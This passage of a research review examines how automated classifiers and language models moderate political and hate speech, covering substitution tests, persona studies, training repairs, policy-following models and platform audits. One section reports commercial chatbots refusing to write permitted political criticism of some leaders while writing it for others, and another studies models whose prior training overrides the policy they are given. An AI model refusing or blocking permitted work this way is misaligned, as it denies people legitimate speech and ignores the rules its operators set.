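Hate speech policies commonly protect people's religion but not their political outlook. Fasching and Lelkes define hate speech as disparaging people for protected characteristics such as race, gender or sexual orientation. A classifier that followed this definition should score "All woke people are evil" lower than "All Christians are evil", so the lower score is not evidence of a mistake. Fasching and Lelkes asked the language models to rate the text "for hate speech" and deliberately gave no definition, to learn what each model would treat as hate speech by default. The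 differences between systems may therefore come from different design choices rather than from a failure to carry out a shared one. In a pilot, each model's verdicts stayed much the same across ten prompts, some with definitions, so the missing definition may not fully explain these differences.

### What the positive sentences add

The positive sentences are a more direct test of whether a group's name alone can raise the score, because they contain no insult. On those without slurs, most systems averaged below 0.02, while Perspective and Mistral's moderation service averaged about 0.1. Mistral's service averaged above 0.1 for positive sentences about Republicans, blind people and white-collar workers. This is the study's clearest sign of a shortcut feature, because no sensible policy forbids praising blind people.

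The effect is small, since an average score of 0.1 is far below the level at which Mistral's service flags a sentence. But some sentences could still score high. If the service scored one positive sentence in ten near 1 and the rest near 0, the average would be about 0.1, but the service would wrongly flag a tenth of the positive sentences.

Much larger differences appeared for groups with extreme views. Mistral's service scored positive sentences about white nationalists and members of the Ku Klux Klan above 0.99, while OpenAI's gave them 0.02 and 0.03. Fasching and Lelkes infer that Mistral's service uses the group's identity as a primary signal and that OpenAI's prioritizes the sentiment of the sentence. This is plausible, but it is unclear which service made the mistake. Many platforms forbid praise of the Klan, and a moderator enforcing such a rule would remove "All KKK members are great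 people" and regard OpenAI's score as a serious failure.

"Alt-right members" are a more contested case. Mistral's service gave positive sentences about them an average score of 0.957, while GPT-4o gave them 0.000. Substitution tests cannot settle whether such praise breaks a rule, because that depends on whether the platform treats the alt-right as a hateful movement or as a political tendency that people may support.

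Separate scores for the neutral sentences would help here, but Fasching and Lelkes do not report them. "All alt-right members are human beings" does not praise the group's politics, so a high score for it would be difficult to defend under any policy. If a service scored both the praise and the neutral sentence high, the name alone would be the likely cause. A service that scored only the praise high would apparently be responding to the praise.

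The systems also scored positive sentences containing slurs differently. For sentences with slurs for Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average scores were between 0.855 and 0.998, and those of OpenAI's service were between 0.018 and 0.142. Claude's scores fit a rule that forbids the words themselves, while OpenAI's fit a rule against hostility, which would presumably penalize fewer people for using a reclaimed slur affectionately.

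### When a swap changes the meaning

Replacing the group named in a sentence can also change what the sentence means. "All immigrants need to go back to where they came from" is a familiar xenophobic demand, but Fasching and Lelkes's method also generates "All graduate students need to go back to where they came from", which is merely odd. "All Nazis are evil" is a common moral judgment, while the same claim about Jews is hateful. Scores for these pairs should differ, so a study that counts every difference as inconsistent treatment will exaggerate the problem.

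Political terms make this especially hard to avoid. "Farmers took fertiliser to the dam" and "Anarchists took fertiliser to the dam" differ by one word, but the second would make some readers think of a bomb. A higher score for the second sentence might reflect a prejudice against anarchists or a reasonable inference about fertiliser, and the substitution test gives the same result either way.

Hartmann and colleagues tried to limit the problem by using neutral terms in mostly short, explicit sentences. This makes the comparison fairer, but most political argument isn't written that way. Fasching and Lelkes concede that their templates can't reproduce coded language, cultural references or new slang. People also rarely post sentences like "Some Lutherans are diluting our heritage", so a classifier's scores for them may not predict its scores for ordinary posts.

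When Hartmann and colleagues swapped terms in real posts from an existing dataset, the effect varied more from post to post because the term interacted with its context. Labellers had also marked 85% of the posts containing these terms as hate speech, leaving few harmless ones for the most important comparison.

*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), a study of language models as hate speech classifiers, argues that most outside audits can't show whether a classifier applies a different standard to each group or the test sentences about each group differ in vocabulary and grammar. Matching the sentences rules out the second explanation, so it is still worth the effort. However, the study also found that counting the pairs in which a model judges both sentences correctly adds almost nothing to ordinary accuracy. Checking whether a model's errors on the two sentences were correlated was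 more useful, because it distinguished systematic bias from random noise.

### Condemning sexism in political argument

Functional tests of counter-speech usually consist of short invented sentences. *Online Anti-sexist Speech* (Dutta and Banducci, 2025) instead used real tweets from 2022 about women in the British Parliament, focusing on the days around particular controversies. One controversy began when a newspaper reported a claim that the Labour politician Angela Rayner had tried to distract Boris Johnson by crossing and uncrossing her legs. Tweets condemning the story would probably mention her legs, and so share vocabulary with the sexist tweets.

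Dutta and Banducci asked five open language models, using four styles of prompt, to classify 1,343 tweets that annotators had labelled as sexist, anti-sexist or neither. The highest accuracy was 84%, but accuracy is misleading here because the three categories were very unequal in size. When each category's success rate counted equally, no model averaged more than 56%, while a program that always gave the same answer would score 33%. The models used both the "sexist" and "anti-sexist" labels too often, and Dutta and Banducci conclude that the models often confuse counter-speech with the abuse it opposes.

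For 510 of the tweets, three experts voted and the researchers adopted the label with the fewest votes, to preserve minority interpretations. If two experts labeled a tweet "neither" and one labeled it "anti-sexist", it counted as anti-sexist, and a model that agreed with the two experts was marked wrong. The models might therefore have scored higher if the labels had been set by majority vote.

This objection doesn't apply to the most worrying error, which is calling one of these anti-sexist tweets sexist. No tweet received both a "sexist" and an "anti-sexist" vote, so a model that made this error contradicted all three experts. The overall scores combine this error with less serious ones, such as calling an anti-sexist tweet neutral, so they don't show how common it was.

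Sending uncertain cases to human reviewers would not have worked well as a way to catch these mistakes. Dutta and Banducci measured the models' uncertainty with perplexity, which is 1 when a model is completely sure of its output and rises as it becomes less sure. With one style of prompt, Mistral-7B, the best of the five models, was almost equally confident about tweets that divided the experts (average perplexity 1.25) and tweets that didn't (1.24).

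All five models had at most eight billion parameters, and much larger ones may do better. The tweets also differ from one another in many ways, so the study can't show which words or features misled the models.

### Political personas

Another kind of controlled test keeps the post the same and changes the instructions. In two 2025 studies, researchers told language models to adopt a persona, a short description of an imaginary person, and then decide whether a post was hateful. In both, they first had the models answer the Political Compass Test as each persona. This questionnaire places people on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from authoritarian to libertarian. The researchers then selected the most extreme personas.

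The studies' findings seem to conflict. *The Impact of Persona-based Political Perspectives on Hateful Content Detection* (Civelli, Bernardelle and Demartini, 2025) gave 60 personas to one model that reads both pictures and text, and had it judge 1,000 memes and 1,000 tweets with pictures. Personas from the same quarter of the political compass agreed hardly more often than personas from different quarters. The researchers concluded that political persona had very little effect on hate speech detection.

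*Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues, 2025) tested six models with 400 personas each. The personas again made little difference to overall accuracy. But the three text-only models also classified 688 Reddit statements attacking political groups, all of which the dataset's labellers had marked as hateful. With left-wing personas, Llama-3.1-70B flagged 70% of the attacks on liberals and 56% of those on Republicans. With right-wing personas, it flagged 51% and 68%. Qwen2.5-32B showed the same partisan pattern. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B flagged more with left-wing personas whichever side the statement attacked.

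The two sets of results fit together once one compares the material. Both teams measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which has the same scale as Fleiss' kappa:

| Study | Model | Material | Same quarter | Different quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Idefics3-8B | General memes | 0.863 | 0.851 |
| Later | Idefics3-8B | General memes | 0.863 | 0.843 |
| Later | Llama-3.1-8B | General hate speech | 0.836 | 0.826 |
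| Later | Llama-3.1-8B | Attacks on political groups | 0.654 | 0.562 |
| Later | Llama-3.1-70B | General hate speech | 0.878 | 0.840 |
| Later | Llama-3.1-70B | Attacks on political groups | 0.583 | 0.414 |

The studies found nearly the same result when they tested the same model on the same meme benchmark. The gap grows when the posts concern politics, from 0.010 to 0.092 for the small Llama model and from 0.038 to 0.169 for the large one. Model size matters too, but the earlier study found little effect mainly because the left and right would disagree little about most of its material. A company that tested its system only on general hate speech would probably miss the effect for the same reason.

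The later result shows that instructions can shift a model's judgment of political hostility in a partisan direction while its overall accuracy stays the same. All 688 statements were labelled hateful, so the study could measure missed violations but not wrongful flags. It therefore doesn't show whether a left-wing persona would also flag legitimate criticism of liberals. It also doesn't show that these models favour a party by default, since the researchers asked them to play political extremists, which a platform has no reason to do.

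### Requests to write political criticism

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) varied the country in a request rather than in a post. Researchers asked ten commercial models to write flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders around the world. On average, the models refused 14% of requests about countries that permit such criticism and 34% of requests about countries that restrict it. Some models refused to write a flyer criticising Xi Jinping, citing a general policy against criticising named leaders, but wrote one criticising Donald Trump.

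The Oversight Board used only a few prompts and could not determine the cause, which might be the training data, later training, deliberate restrictions or some combination. It also tested whether models would write content, not how they would classify it. A model that refuses to write a flyer against the King of Thailand might still classify an existing one as permitted, because the refusal may come from caution about helping someone do something dangerous.

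## Experiments that try to close the gap

Repairs can help show how a classifier came to depend on a word, which controlled tests leave open. If an error disappears when engineers change one thing and keep everything else fixed, that thing was probably part of the cause. An error that remains after the change must have at least one other cause.

### Changing the mix of examples

Dixon and colleagues, who studied toxicity models that flagged harmless comments for naming a group, also tried one of the first fixes. In their training set, words such as "gay" were far more common in toxic comments than in comments generally. They added Wikipedia passages containing the affected words, assuming that encyclopedia text is rarely toxic, and trained a control model with the same amount of randomly chosen extra text. The targeted additions made error rates more equal across identity terms and hardly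 affected overall performance. Because the control had just as much extra text, the improvement suggests that the problem was the mix of examples containing those words, rather than a general shortage of harmless text.

Some differences between the terms remained, and the repair covered only words the researchers had thought to list. Encyclopedia articles also poorly represent how people argue about politics.

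Reweighting takes less work than adding comments because it needs no new text. In the earlier example of "The river is ours", the engineers could count each of their 300 permitted comments with the slogan about 44 times when they calculate the loss. Those comments would then have about as much total weight as they would if the engineers added 13,000 more. But this gives the classifier no new examples of how peaceful people use the slogan, and any mistaken label among the 300 also counts about 44 times.

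### Training for the worst-off group

Reweighting requires somebody to choose the weights. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, adjusts them during training. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020) developed it for neural networks in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, which is also the origin of the waterbird pictures in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*. Engineers first divide the training examples into groups, usually by combining the label with a feature they suspect. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, so large groups dominate. Group DRO minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

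minimise over θ: max over g of L_g(θ)

Here θ is the classifier's parameters, and L_g(θ) is its average loss on group g. In practice, training keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high losses, and updates the classifier using the weighted losses.

Suppose again that the classifier can detect the slogan and nothing else. Ordinary training gives comments with the slogan a score of 0.70 and the rest a score of 0.05. The loss for each group is then as follows:

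| Group | Comments | Loss after ordinary training | Loss after group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat, with slogan | 700 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| Permitted, with slogan | 300 | 1.20 | 0.69 |
| Threat, without slogan | 450 | 3.00 | 0.69 |
| Permitted, without slogan | 8,550 | 0.05 | 0.69 |

Any score other than 0.50 would leave either the threats or the permitted comments with a loss above 0.69, so group DRO gives every comment 0.50. The classifier no longer uses the slogan, but it also can't tell threats from permitted comments, and its average loss has risen from 0.24 to 0.69. A real classifier can avoid this by learning what threats look like, which the method is meant to encourage.

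The standard test uses CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity and for the groups they mention. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) measured accuracy separately for toxic and non-toxic comments about each of eight identities. An ordinary model was right on about 92% of all comments but only 56% of the worst group. A version of group DRO that divided comments by label and by whether they mentioned Black people raised accuracy on the worst group to about 70% and lowered overall accuracy to about 90%.

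Most of this improvement didn't depend on correcting for identity, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that the ordinary model had learned a shortcut based on identity. When Koh and colleagues gave toxic and non-toxic comments equal weight, without using any information about identity, the worst group still reached about 69%. Toxic comments were a small minority of the training set, so an ordinary model could do well on average while missing many of them, and balancing the two labels corrects that.

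After the repair, the classifier was still wrong on about three in ten comments in its worst group. Sagawa and colleagues also found that group DRO gives little benefit when a large network can fit every training example, because then no group has a high training loss. They had to regularize the network or stop training early. The need to name the groups in advance is a more serious limitation for political speech, because none of the eight identities in the test is a political affiliation and a slogan may first appear after training has finished. The method that Grunenwald and colleagues tested in 2026 doesn't need a list of groups, because it compares several datasets, but somebody still has to find datasets in which the slogan's link to threats varies.

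### Changing only the deciding words

Another approach is to train on pairs of examples, each made up of an original and an edited version with the opposite label. In *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020) asked workers to reverse the opinion in a film review while changing as little else as possible. Classifiers trained only on the original reviews did badly on the edited ones, apparently because they had relied on words that often appeared alongside praise or complaint without expressing it. Classifiers trained on the original and edited reviews together did well on both kinds.

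A pair for the dam classifier might be "Shoot the dam engineers" and "Thank the dam engineers". The words "the dam engineers" appear once with each label, so within the pair they don't indicate which sentence is a threat.

But the editors' choice of which words to change can teach the classifier a new shortcut. *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (Sen, Samory and colleagues, 2022) tested classifiers for sexism and hate speech on harmless sentences containing gendered and identity terms. Classifiers trained with edited pairs wrongly flagged these sentences more often than those trained on the original data. The false flags were most frequent when the editors had changed only words central to the definition of sexism or hatred, and more varied edits reduced them.

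This could happen with the pair about the engineers, which teaches the classifier that the word "shoot" determines the label, although "He told us to shoot the engineers, and I called the police" contains the same word. A better pair would keep "shoot" in both sentences and change who says it or whether the writer approves. A team worried about the slogan would likewise have to keep the slogan and vary the threat around it.

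Recent work on guardrails, which screen content for AI systems, applies this idea by changing the rule instead of the content. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tested whether image guardrails change their decision about the same picture when the policy changes. Existing models often recognised risky content but did not reliably follow the new policy. A compact model trained on pairs close to the boundary between permitted and forbidden content did better.

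### Changing the labels

If the problem lies in the labels, none of these repairs addresses the cause. Of the labelling changes described earlier, detailed guidelines made labels more consistent. Asking labellers whether content breaks the rule has more direct support, because Balagopalan and colleagues showed that it reduced a model's wrongful flags.

Vague wording in the policy can also cause bad labels. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, describe a method for finding it:

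1. A person writes a policy, and a language model rewrites it in different words with the same meaning.
2. An automated labelling system, built on GPT-4, labels the same posts once under each version.
3. People review only the posts where the two sets of labels differ, and correct the labels.
4. They redraft the policy to remove whatever caused the disagreement, and start again.

The team repeated this until the two sets of labels agreed closely, with an F1 score above 0.9. F1 is 2PR ÷ (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, so it is high only when both are high.

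The method saves a great deal of human labelling and exposes phrases that can be read two ways. It is much less likely to catch a mistake that occurs under both wordings. If the labelling system treated every quoted threat as a threat under either wording, the labels would match and nobody would review those posts.

Other researchers keep the disagreement between labellers and model it. In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2022) trained one network to predict each labeller's answer separately. It matched or outperformed a network trained on majority votes, and the spread of its predictions better indicated how much people disagreed. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) had developers choose a jury, for example by specifying how many members come from each group. A model then predicted how such jurors would vote. The juries that practitioners chose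 changed 14% of the classifier's decisions.

Those 14% of decisions depend on whose judgment counts, so retraining on the same majority votes would not have changed them. But jurors give their own opinions rather than apply a written policy, so a platform may find the predicted split among jurors more useful than their verdict, because it can use the split to send contested posts to a reviewer who knows the idiom.

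### Training a model to follow any policy

Chakrabarti and colleagues built a nine-billion-parameter model, also called CoPE, that takes a policy and a post and returns 1 if the post fits the policy's definition and 0 if it doesn't. They wanted the model to base its answers on the policy, so they trained it on contradictory examples in which the same post breaks one policy and complies with another.

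The researchers wrote a moderate policy for each of seven subjects, including hate speech, harassment and violent threats, then four others ranging from very permissive to very strict. For some subjects they made further versions by deleting a single definition or protected group. One original policy could produce 15 to 25 variants, each with its own labels for the same posts.

This makes a fixed reaction to a group's name much less useful. Suppose half the policies forbid a post and half permit it. A model that reads only the post can do no better than give it a score of 0.5, for an average loss of 0.69, while a model that also applies the policy can bring the loss close to zero. A model might still just estimate how strict a policy sounds. The policy versions that differ by one deleted group help prevent this, because the deletion changes the label only for posts about that group.

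On held-out posts and policies, CoPE had an F1 of 91% for hate speech, against 87% for GPT-4o. For harassment, CoPE scored 73%, while GPT-4o scored 30% because it caught only 17% of the harassing posts. These tests come from CoPE's developers, who built the policies and labels with the same procedure they had used for training. On Ethos, an outside dataset of hate speech, CoPE and GPT-4o tied at 84%, and Llama Guard 3, which has a fixed list of forbidden categories, scored 83%.

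Chakrabarti and colleagues did not audit CoPE for bias between groups. They suggest that contradictory training may reduce some biases but leave this open. They trained and tested CoPE only in English.

### gpt-oss-safeguard and fuller policies

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a harder test, in which a model receives several policies at once and passes only if its verdict is correct under every one. The larger of OpenAI's two models passed 46.3% of the time, compared with 32.5% for the general model OpenAI built it from, so the extra training probably helped. The 46.3% score may still reflect high accuracy on each policy. If there were ten policies and the errors were independent, a model that was right about 93% of the time on each would pass fewer than half the tests.

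*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), an independent benchmark, tests whether models can list every rule broken in each of 1,000 conversations with chatbots, using policies written for those conversations. The simplest policies contain about 16 independent rules. The next level adds exceptions and conditions, and the hardest policies express everything in invented terms.

| Model and method | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | Invented terms |
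|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |

The figures are the share of cases in which a model found exactly the right set of rules. In the one-rule method, the researchers asked about each rule separately and supplied the relevant parts of the policy. This raised gpt-oss-safeguard's result on exceptions and conditions from 2.0% to 42.3%. About two-fifths of its failures at that level therefore came from having to find and combine the relevant rules. Even with this help, the model got more than half the cases wrong. The method also takes a lot of computation, because a policy with 29 rules needs 29 separate judgments.

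The answer key came from majority votes among language models, and experts checked only a sample. If one label in a hundred were wrong, about a quarter of the 29-rule answers would contain a mistake, and even a perfect model would fail those cases. Scores are also low because the test requires an exact list, while a platform may only need to know whether to remove a post. But Zhang and colleagues also found a familiar error, in which GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a statement as endorsed by a chatbot when the chatbot had denied it or attributed it to somebody else.

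*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 4,000 Bluesky posts. Given only short descriptions of the forbidden categories, the models flagged far more random posts than human annotators did. Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the flags and raised F1 by up to 25%. The posts and models stayed the same, so missing detail in the instructions had caused many of the wrongful flags. But the figures for random posts are imprecise, because annotators judged only about 27 of the 1,000 random posts unsafe.

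Fuller instructions helped specialised models less. Llama Guard 4, which Meta trained on its own list of dangers, had an F1 of 0.14 on random posts without Bluesky's policy and 0.24 with it. The general model that Meta built it from scored 0.44 with the same policy. Specialised training may have made Llama Guard hard to adapt to another policy, but it is also much smaller than the general model. Shieldstral, whose developers trained it to accept different policies, flagged 34% of random posts under Bluesky's policy, against 10% for the corresponding general model.

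### One post and two policies

A platform can test whether a model follows the text by changing one clause. In an invented example, both policies contain this rule:

*Remove posts that call for a person's death.*

Policy 2 adds an exception:

*Allow such a post if it is aimed at a head of state and names no time or weapon.*

The test post is "Death to the dictator. He drank our river dry." A good test also includes posts on which the exception should have no effect:

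| Post | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "Death to the dictator. He drank our river dry." | Remove | Allow |
| "Death to the dictator. Bring your rifles at six." | Remove | Remove |
| "Death to my neighbour. He drank our well dry." | Remove | Remove |
| "The dictator opened the dam today." | Allow | Allow |

A model that removes the first post under both policies hasn't applied the exception. One that allows the first three posts under Policy 2 has applied it too broadly, perhaps by treating the new clause as a sign that the platform is lenient. Testing only the first post would miss this error.

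Real definitions contain similar clauses. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026) gave models a definition under which insults do not count as hate speech unless they target an identity group. Exceptions can also make models less consistent. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) compared three runs of the same questions and found that answers were generally less stable when the definition contained an exception.

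Weng, Feng and Xie ran a larger test of this kind in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026). They gave four models records of AI agents' actions and asked whether the behaviour was safe. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, almost always in the right direction, so the models were clearly using the policy. But rewriting a policy without changing its meaning also changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, on top of the changes that came from repeating the same question. For three of the four models, the rewrite that changed the most verdicts only moved the exceptions to a section at the front.

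In Weng and colleagues' results, the smallest effect of a real change to the policy is more than three times the largest effect of a cosmetic one, which doesn't support their conclusion that the models react to both with comparable strength. The cosmetic effect is still a problem, because a platform that tidies its policy's wording can unknowingly change thousands of decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol, a larger model that they tested separately, showed no excess changes after rewording.

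### Errors that survive every definition

*What Types of Hate Speech Samples Do LLMs Struggle With?* (Dragomir, 2026), a bachelor's thesis, tested two small models on 3,728 sentences under seven definitions of hate speech. Three of the definitions were written for the experiment, and the others drew on Meta's policy, Reddit's policy, Croatian criminal law and academic theory. Llama 3 misclassified 355 sentences under all seven definitions, and Qwen2.5 misclassified 228.

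Most of these sentences opposed or reported hatred. A typical example is "Statements like 'women are scum' are deeply hurtful." Under the most basic definition, Llama classified only 3% of such quotations correctly. A stricter definition that explicitly excluded references to hate speech raised this to 22%, and the one based on Reddit's policy raised it to 34%, which still left most of them misclassified.

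Dragomir used the same labels as the correct answers for all seven definitions, which makes some other results hard to interpret. Under the Croatian definition, Qwen missed 469 sentences that the dataset labels hateful, compared with 133 under the basic one. Dragomir regards this as excessive caution, but Qwen could have followed the definition correctly in some of these cases. The Croatian definition covers public incitement to violence or hatred, and an insulting sentence may not amount to incitement. The results for the quotations don't have this problem, because none of the definitions would plausibly treat condemning hatred as hatred.

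In *Alignment Inertia*, Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026) tried to measure directly how often a model's earlier training overrides a policy. They first asked two small models, without giving them a policy, whether to remove or allow each of 500 posts from a hate speech dataset. When then given a permissive policy that forbade only explicit dehumanisation, Llama 3.1 repeated 49% of its original removals and Mistral repeated 27%. Under a restrictive policy against slurs and all offensive content, the models still allowed 52% and 42%, respectively, of the posts they had originally allowed.

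These figures probably exaggerate the resistance, because they count every repeated removal as a failure, even those the policy required. The permissive policy still forbids dehumanising posts, so a model that follows it should repeat some removals. Llama repeated about 183, and 150 of the 500 posts were labelled as hate speech.

The same objection applies to a more surprising finding by Barreto and colleagues. When they fine-tuned the models on examples labelled under the new policies, measured resistance increased in six of eight cases. For Llama under the restrictive policy, the increase came mostly from posts labelled neither hateful nor offensive. The model still allowed about 95% of these posts, but a policy against offensive content gives no obvious reason to remove them, so the fine-tuned model may have been applying the new rule more accurately than before.

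### Has moderation become a writing problem?

Chakrabarti and colleagues argue that models like CoPE turn machine learning work into policy writing. A platform that wrongly removes a slogan could edit a sentence of its policy and test the result the same day, without collecting thousands of labels. Many people in moderation can write policies but can't train classifiers. Small communities could also enforce their own rules. OpenAI recommends its models particularly for nuanced subjects and for developers who have too few examples to train a good classifier.

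One counterargument is that a model's existing notion of harm can outweigh the written policy. *LPG* (2026) observes that models reasoning freely tend to skim the policy and rely on their safety training instead. This could explain why Llama misread quotations even when the definition excluded them, but Llama may also simply read quotations poorly.

Another repair could help separate the two explanations. Researchers could write a rule with the same structure about something harmless, such as "Remove restaurant recommendations, but allow posts that quote one in order to disagree." If a model classifies those quotations correctly but still fails on quoted hatred, the more likely cause is what it had already learned about harm. If it fails on both, it probably can't apply this kind of exception, and a larger model or a simpler procedure might help.

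In the Bluesky experiment, fuller instructions removed many wrongful flags, which supports the case for writing better instructions. Some distinctions are easier to show than to define, however, and Majumdar and colleagues also gave models past moderation decisions as examples. The best model did about as well with these as with the full written policy, but at nearly three times the cost. *Case as Judge* (2026) proposes a library of labelled cases that a platform can edit when its policy changes, without retraining the model or rewriting its instructions.

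A model that perfectly applies whatever policy it is given will also enforce a repressive one. Chakrabarti and colleagues cite a Freedom House finding that laws in at least 21 countries require or encourage platforms to use machine learning to remove disfavoured political, social or religious speech. They propose licence terms that forbid some abuses but admit that the terms would be difficult to enforce.

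Political speech also tests how much a written policy can capture. Chakrabarti and colleagues left out criteria that require judging an author's intentions, because their training method needs policies that careful readers apply in the same way. Policy 2 follows that approach by using whether a post names a time or a weapon as the criterion, instead of whether its author means the threat. A model that follows Policy 2 exactly will remove a post that says "Death to the dictator. The march starts at six," because it names a time, even though the time is for the march.

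## Large-scale audits of systems in use

Researchers can audit a system in use to measure how often a platform makes mistakes on what people publish, and whose posts it gets wrong. Controlled tests show only how a classifier reacts to sentences that researchers wrote or altered. But in an audit, researchers have to establish the correct answer for thousands of real items, and they usually see only the platform's final decision.

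### Undeclared political ads on Facebook

Facebook requires anyone who advertises about "social issues, elections or politics" to confirm their identity and declare who paid. Advertisers decide whether the rule applies to them, and Facebook looks for ads they should have declared, mainly through automated review. To measure how well this worked, Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues (2022) collected 33.8 million ads that ran between July 2020 and February 2021 for *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement*.

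Advertisers had declared about 4.1 million of these themselves, and most of the others weren't political. That left about 189,600 undeclared ads that either Facebook or the researchers considered political:

| Facebook's decision | Ads |
|---|---|
| Correctly detected as political | 32,487 |
| Wrongly detected as political | 40,191 |
| Missed | 116,963 |

By this count, 83% of the decisions were wrong, but the table omits more than 29 million ads that nobody considered political and that Facebook rightly left alone. The wrong decisions amount to about 0.5% of all ads in the study. The table also omits ads that Facebook stopped before they ran. Facebook says it rejected about 3.3 million submissions aimed at the United States before Election Day because the advertisers had not completed its authorisation process.

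Le Pochat and colleagues used two methods to decide which ads were political. To check for wrongful detections, three of them read a random sample of 300 American ads that Facebook had detected as political and judged each against Facebook's own definition. They found that 166 (55%) were not political and 65 were, and they could not agree on the other 69. They then applied the 55% rate to all 72,678 ads detected worldwide, although the rate may have been different in other countries.

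The 69 disputed ads count as correct detections in the table. If only the 65 agreed ones counted, Facebook's precision would fall from 45% to 22%. Many of the disputes were about the definition, under which an ad about a social issue is political only if it seeks to influence public opinion. Others were about incidental references, such as a candidate's sign in the yard of a house for sale.

To count missed ads, the researchers considered only the advertiser, because Facebook's rule covers every ad that a candidate or party makes, whatever its content. They compiled lists of political pages from sources such as electoral registers and Facebook's own page categories, then counted every undeclared ad from those pages that Facebook had not detected within 14 days. This method avoids arguments about interpretation, but it undercounts missed ads because it leaves out political ads by other advertisers.

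The wrongly flagged ads were often mundane. Of the 166 in the sample, 73 advertised a commercial product or service, 24 concerned COVID-19 and 18 concerned other health topics. Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Samples of ads misclassified by Facebook* includes a Las Vegas car dealer's invitation to look at new models, and a peanut butter pie recipe that a news app advertised under the heading "US News". The heading might have misled a classifier, but the car ad contains nothing similar. Le Pochat and colleagues attributed only six of the 166 errors to a likely keyword match, such as the shop name "Mayors". Some of the flags may have come from user reports, which Facebook also acts on, rather than from a classifier.

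The missed ads included a discount code for merchandise from US Senator Elizabeth Warren and a German local party's slogan, "Für Sie AKTIV in Inden" ("active for you in Inden"). The text alone would give a classifier little evidence that these ads are political, but the page names make it clear. Le Pochat and colleagues conclude that Facebook's automated detection doesn't learn obvious signals of political intent, and they recommend simple rules that take the advertiser into account.

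This is good evidence of a specification gap, since the written rule depends on who is advertising and the system often failed to apply it. It is weaker evidence that a classifier learned the wrong feature, because Facebook may never have given the classifier the advertiser's identity, in which case more training would not have helped. Either way, looking the advertiser up in a list would have caught most of the misses the researchers counted.

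Le Pochat and colleagues also report that Facebook missed 0.85% of political advertisers' ads in the United States but up to 45% in other countries. They divided the missed ads by all political ads, including those that advertisers had declared, so the rates depend partly on how consistently advertisers declared their ads. Of the ads that political advertisers failed to declare, Facebook detected 3.7% in the United States and 4.9% worldwide. By that measure, detection was no better in the United States than worldwide, although it may have been much worse in some individual countries.

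An earlier audit by Matias and colleagues found a much lower error rate because it measured the share of permitted ads that were flagged, whereas the 55% is the share of Facebook's flags that fell on permitted ads. According to Le Pochat and colleagues, the auditors published their own ads, so they knew in advance how each one should be classified. Facebook wrongly prohibited 10 of 238, or about 4%, and Google prohibited none. One system could easily produce both the 4% and the 55%, because permitted ads vastly outnumber undeclared political ones.

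These results describe Facebook in 2020 and early 2021 and can't show how well Meta detects political ads in 2026. The task has also changed in the European Union, where Meta announced in July 2025 that it would stop accepting political and social issue ads from that October. If Facebook mistakes a car ad there for a political one, the advertiser can no longer solve the problem by declaring the ad as political.

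### What a toxicity filter removes from political debate

Even correct removals change what people can read. In *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*, Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz estimated the size of this change by scoring 5 million American political tweets with Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity scorer, and simulating the removal of those above a threshold. Twitter had already moderated these tweets, so the study measures the effect of additional filtering, not the accuracy of Twitter's moderation.

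A language model first converted each tweet into 768 numbers, giving similar numbers to tweets with similar meanings. Each tweet can be pictured as a point in space, with tweets about a rail strike close together and tweets about gun law somewhere else. All the tweets together form a cloud. The researchers compared the clouds before and after the deletions using the Bhattacharyya distance, which has two parts:

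distance = movement of the cloud's centre + change in the cloud's spread

The first part measures the movement relative to how widely the points are scattered. If the centre and the spread stay the same, the distance is zero. Deleting tweets at random left the distance practically unchanged, so having fewer tweets doesn't by itself increase it.

Deleting tweets with a toxicity score above 0.8 removed 3% of the tweets and produced a distance of about 0.7. For comparison, the researchers used a program to sort the tweets into 67 topics and deleted whole topics at random. Deleting four topics produced about the same distance but removed 6% of the tweets.

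The toxicity filter changed the centre and spread of the cloud by about as much as eliminating four topics would have, although it did not eliminate four topics. About 96% of the change was in the spread, which shrank because the filter disproportionately removed tweets far from the centre. The remaining debate was therefore less varied, but its average position had hardly moved. The filter removed the most tweets from the topic of insults against politicians, and it also removed many about racism, Donald Trump and the Black Lives Matter movement.

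By design, the measure does not account for whether content is worth keeping, so removing a death threat can count as much as removing an argument. Tone may also affect it. If the 768 numbers partly encode swearing, deleting tweets with swearing will change the cloud even when other people have expressed the same opinions politely.

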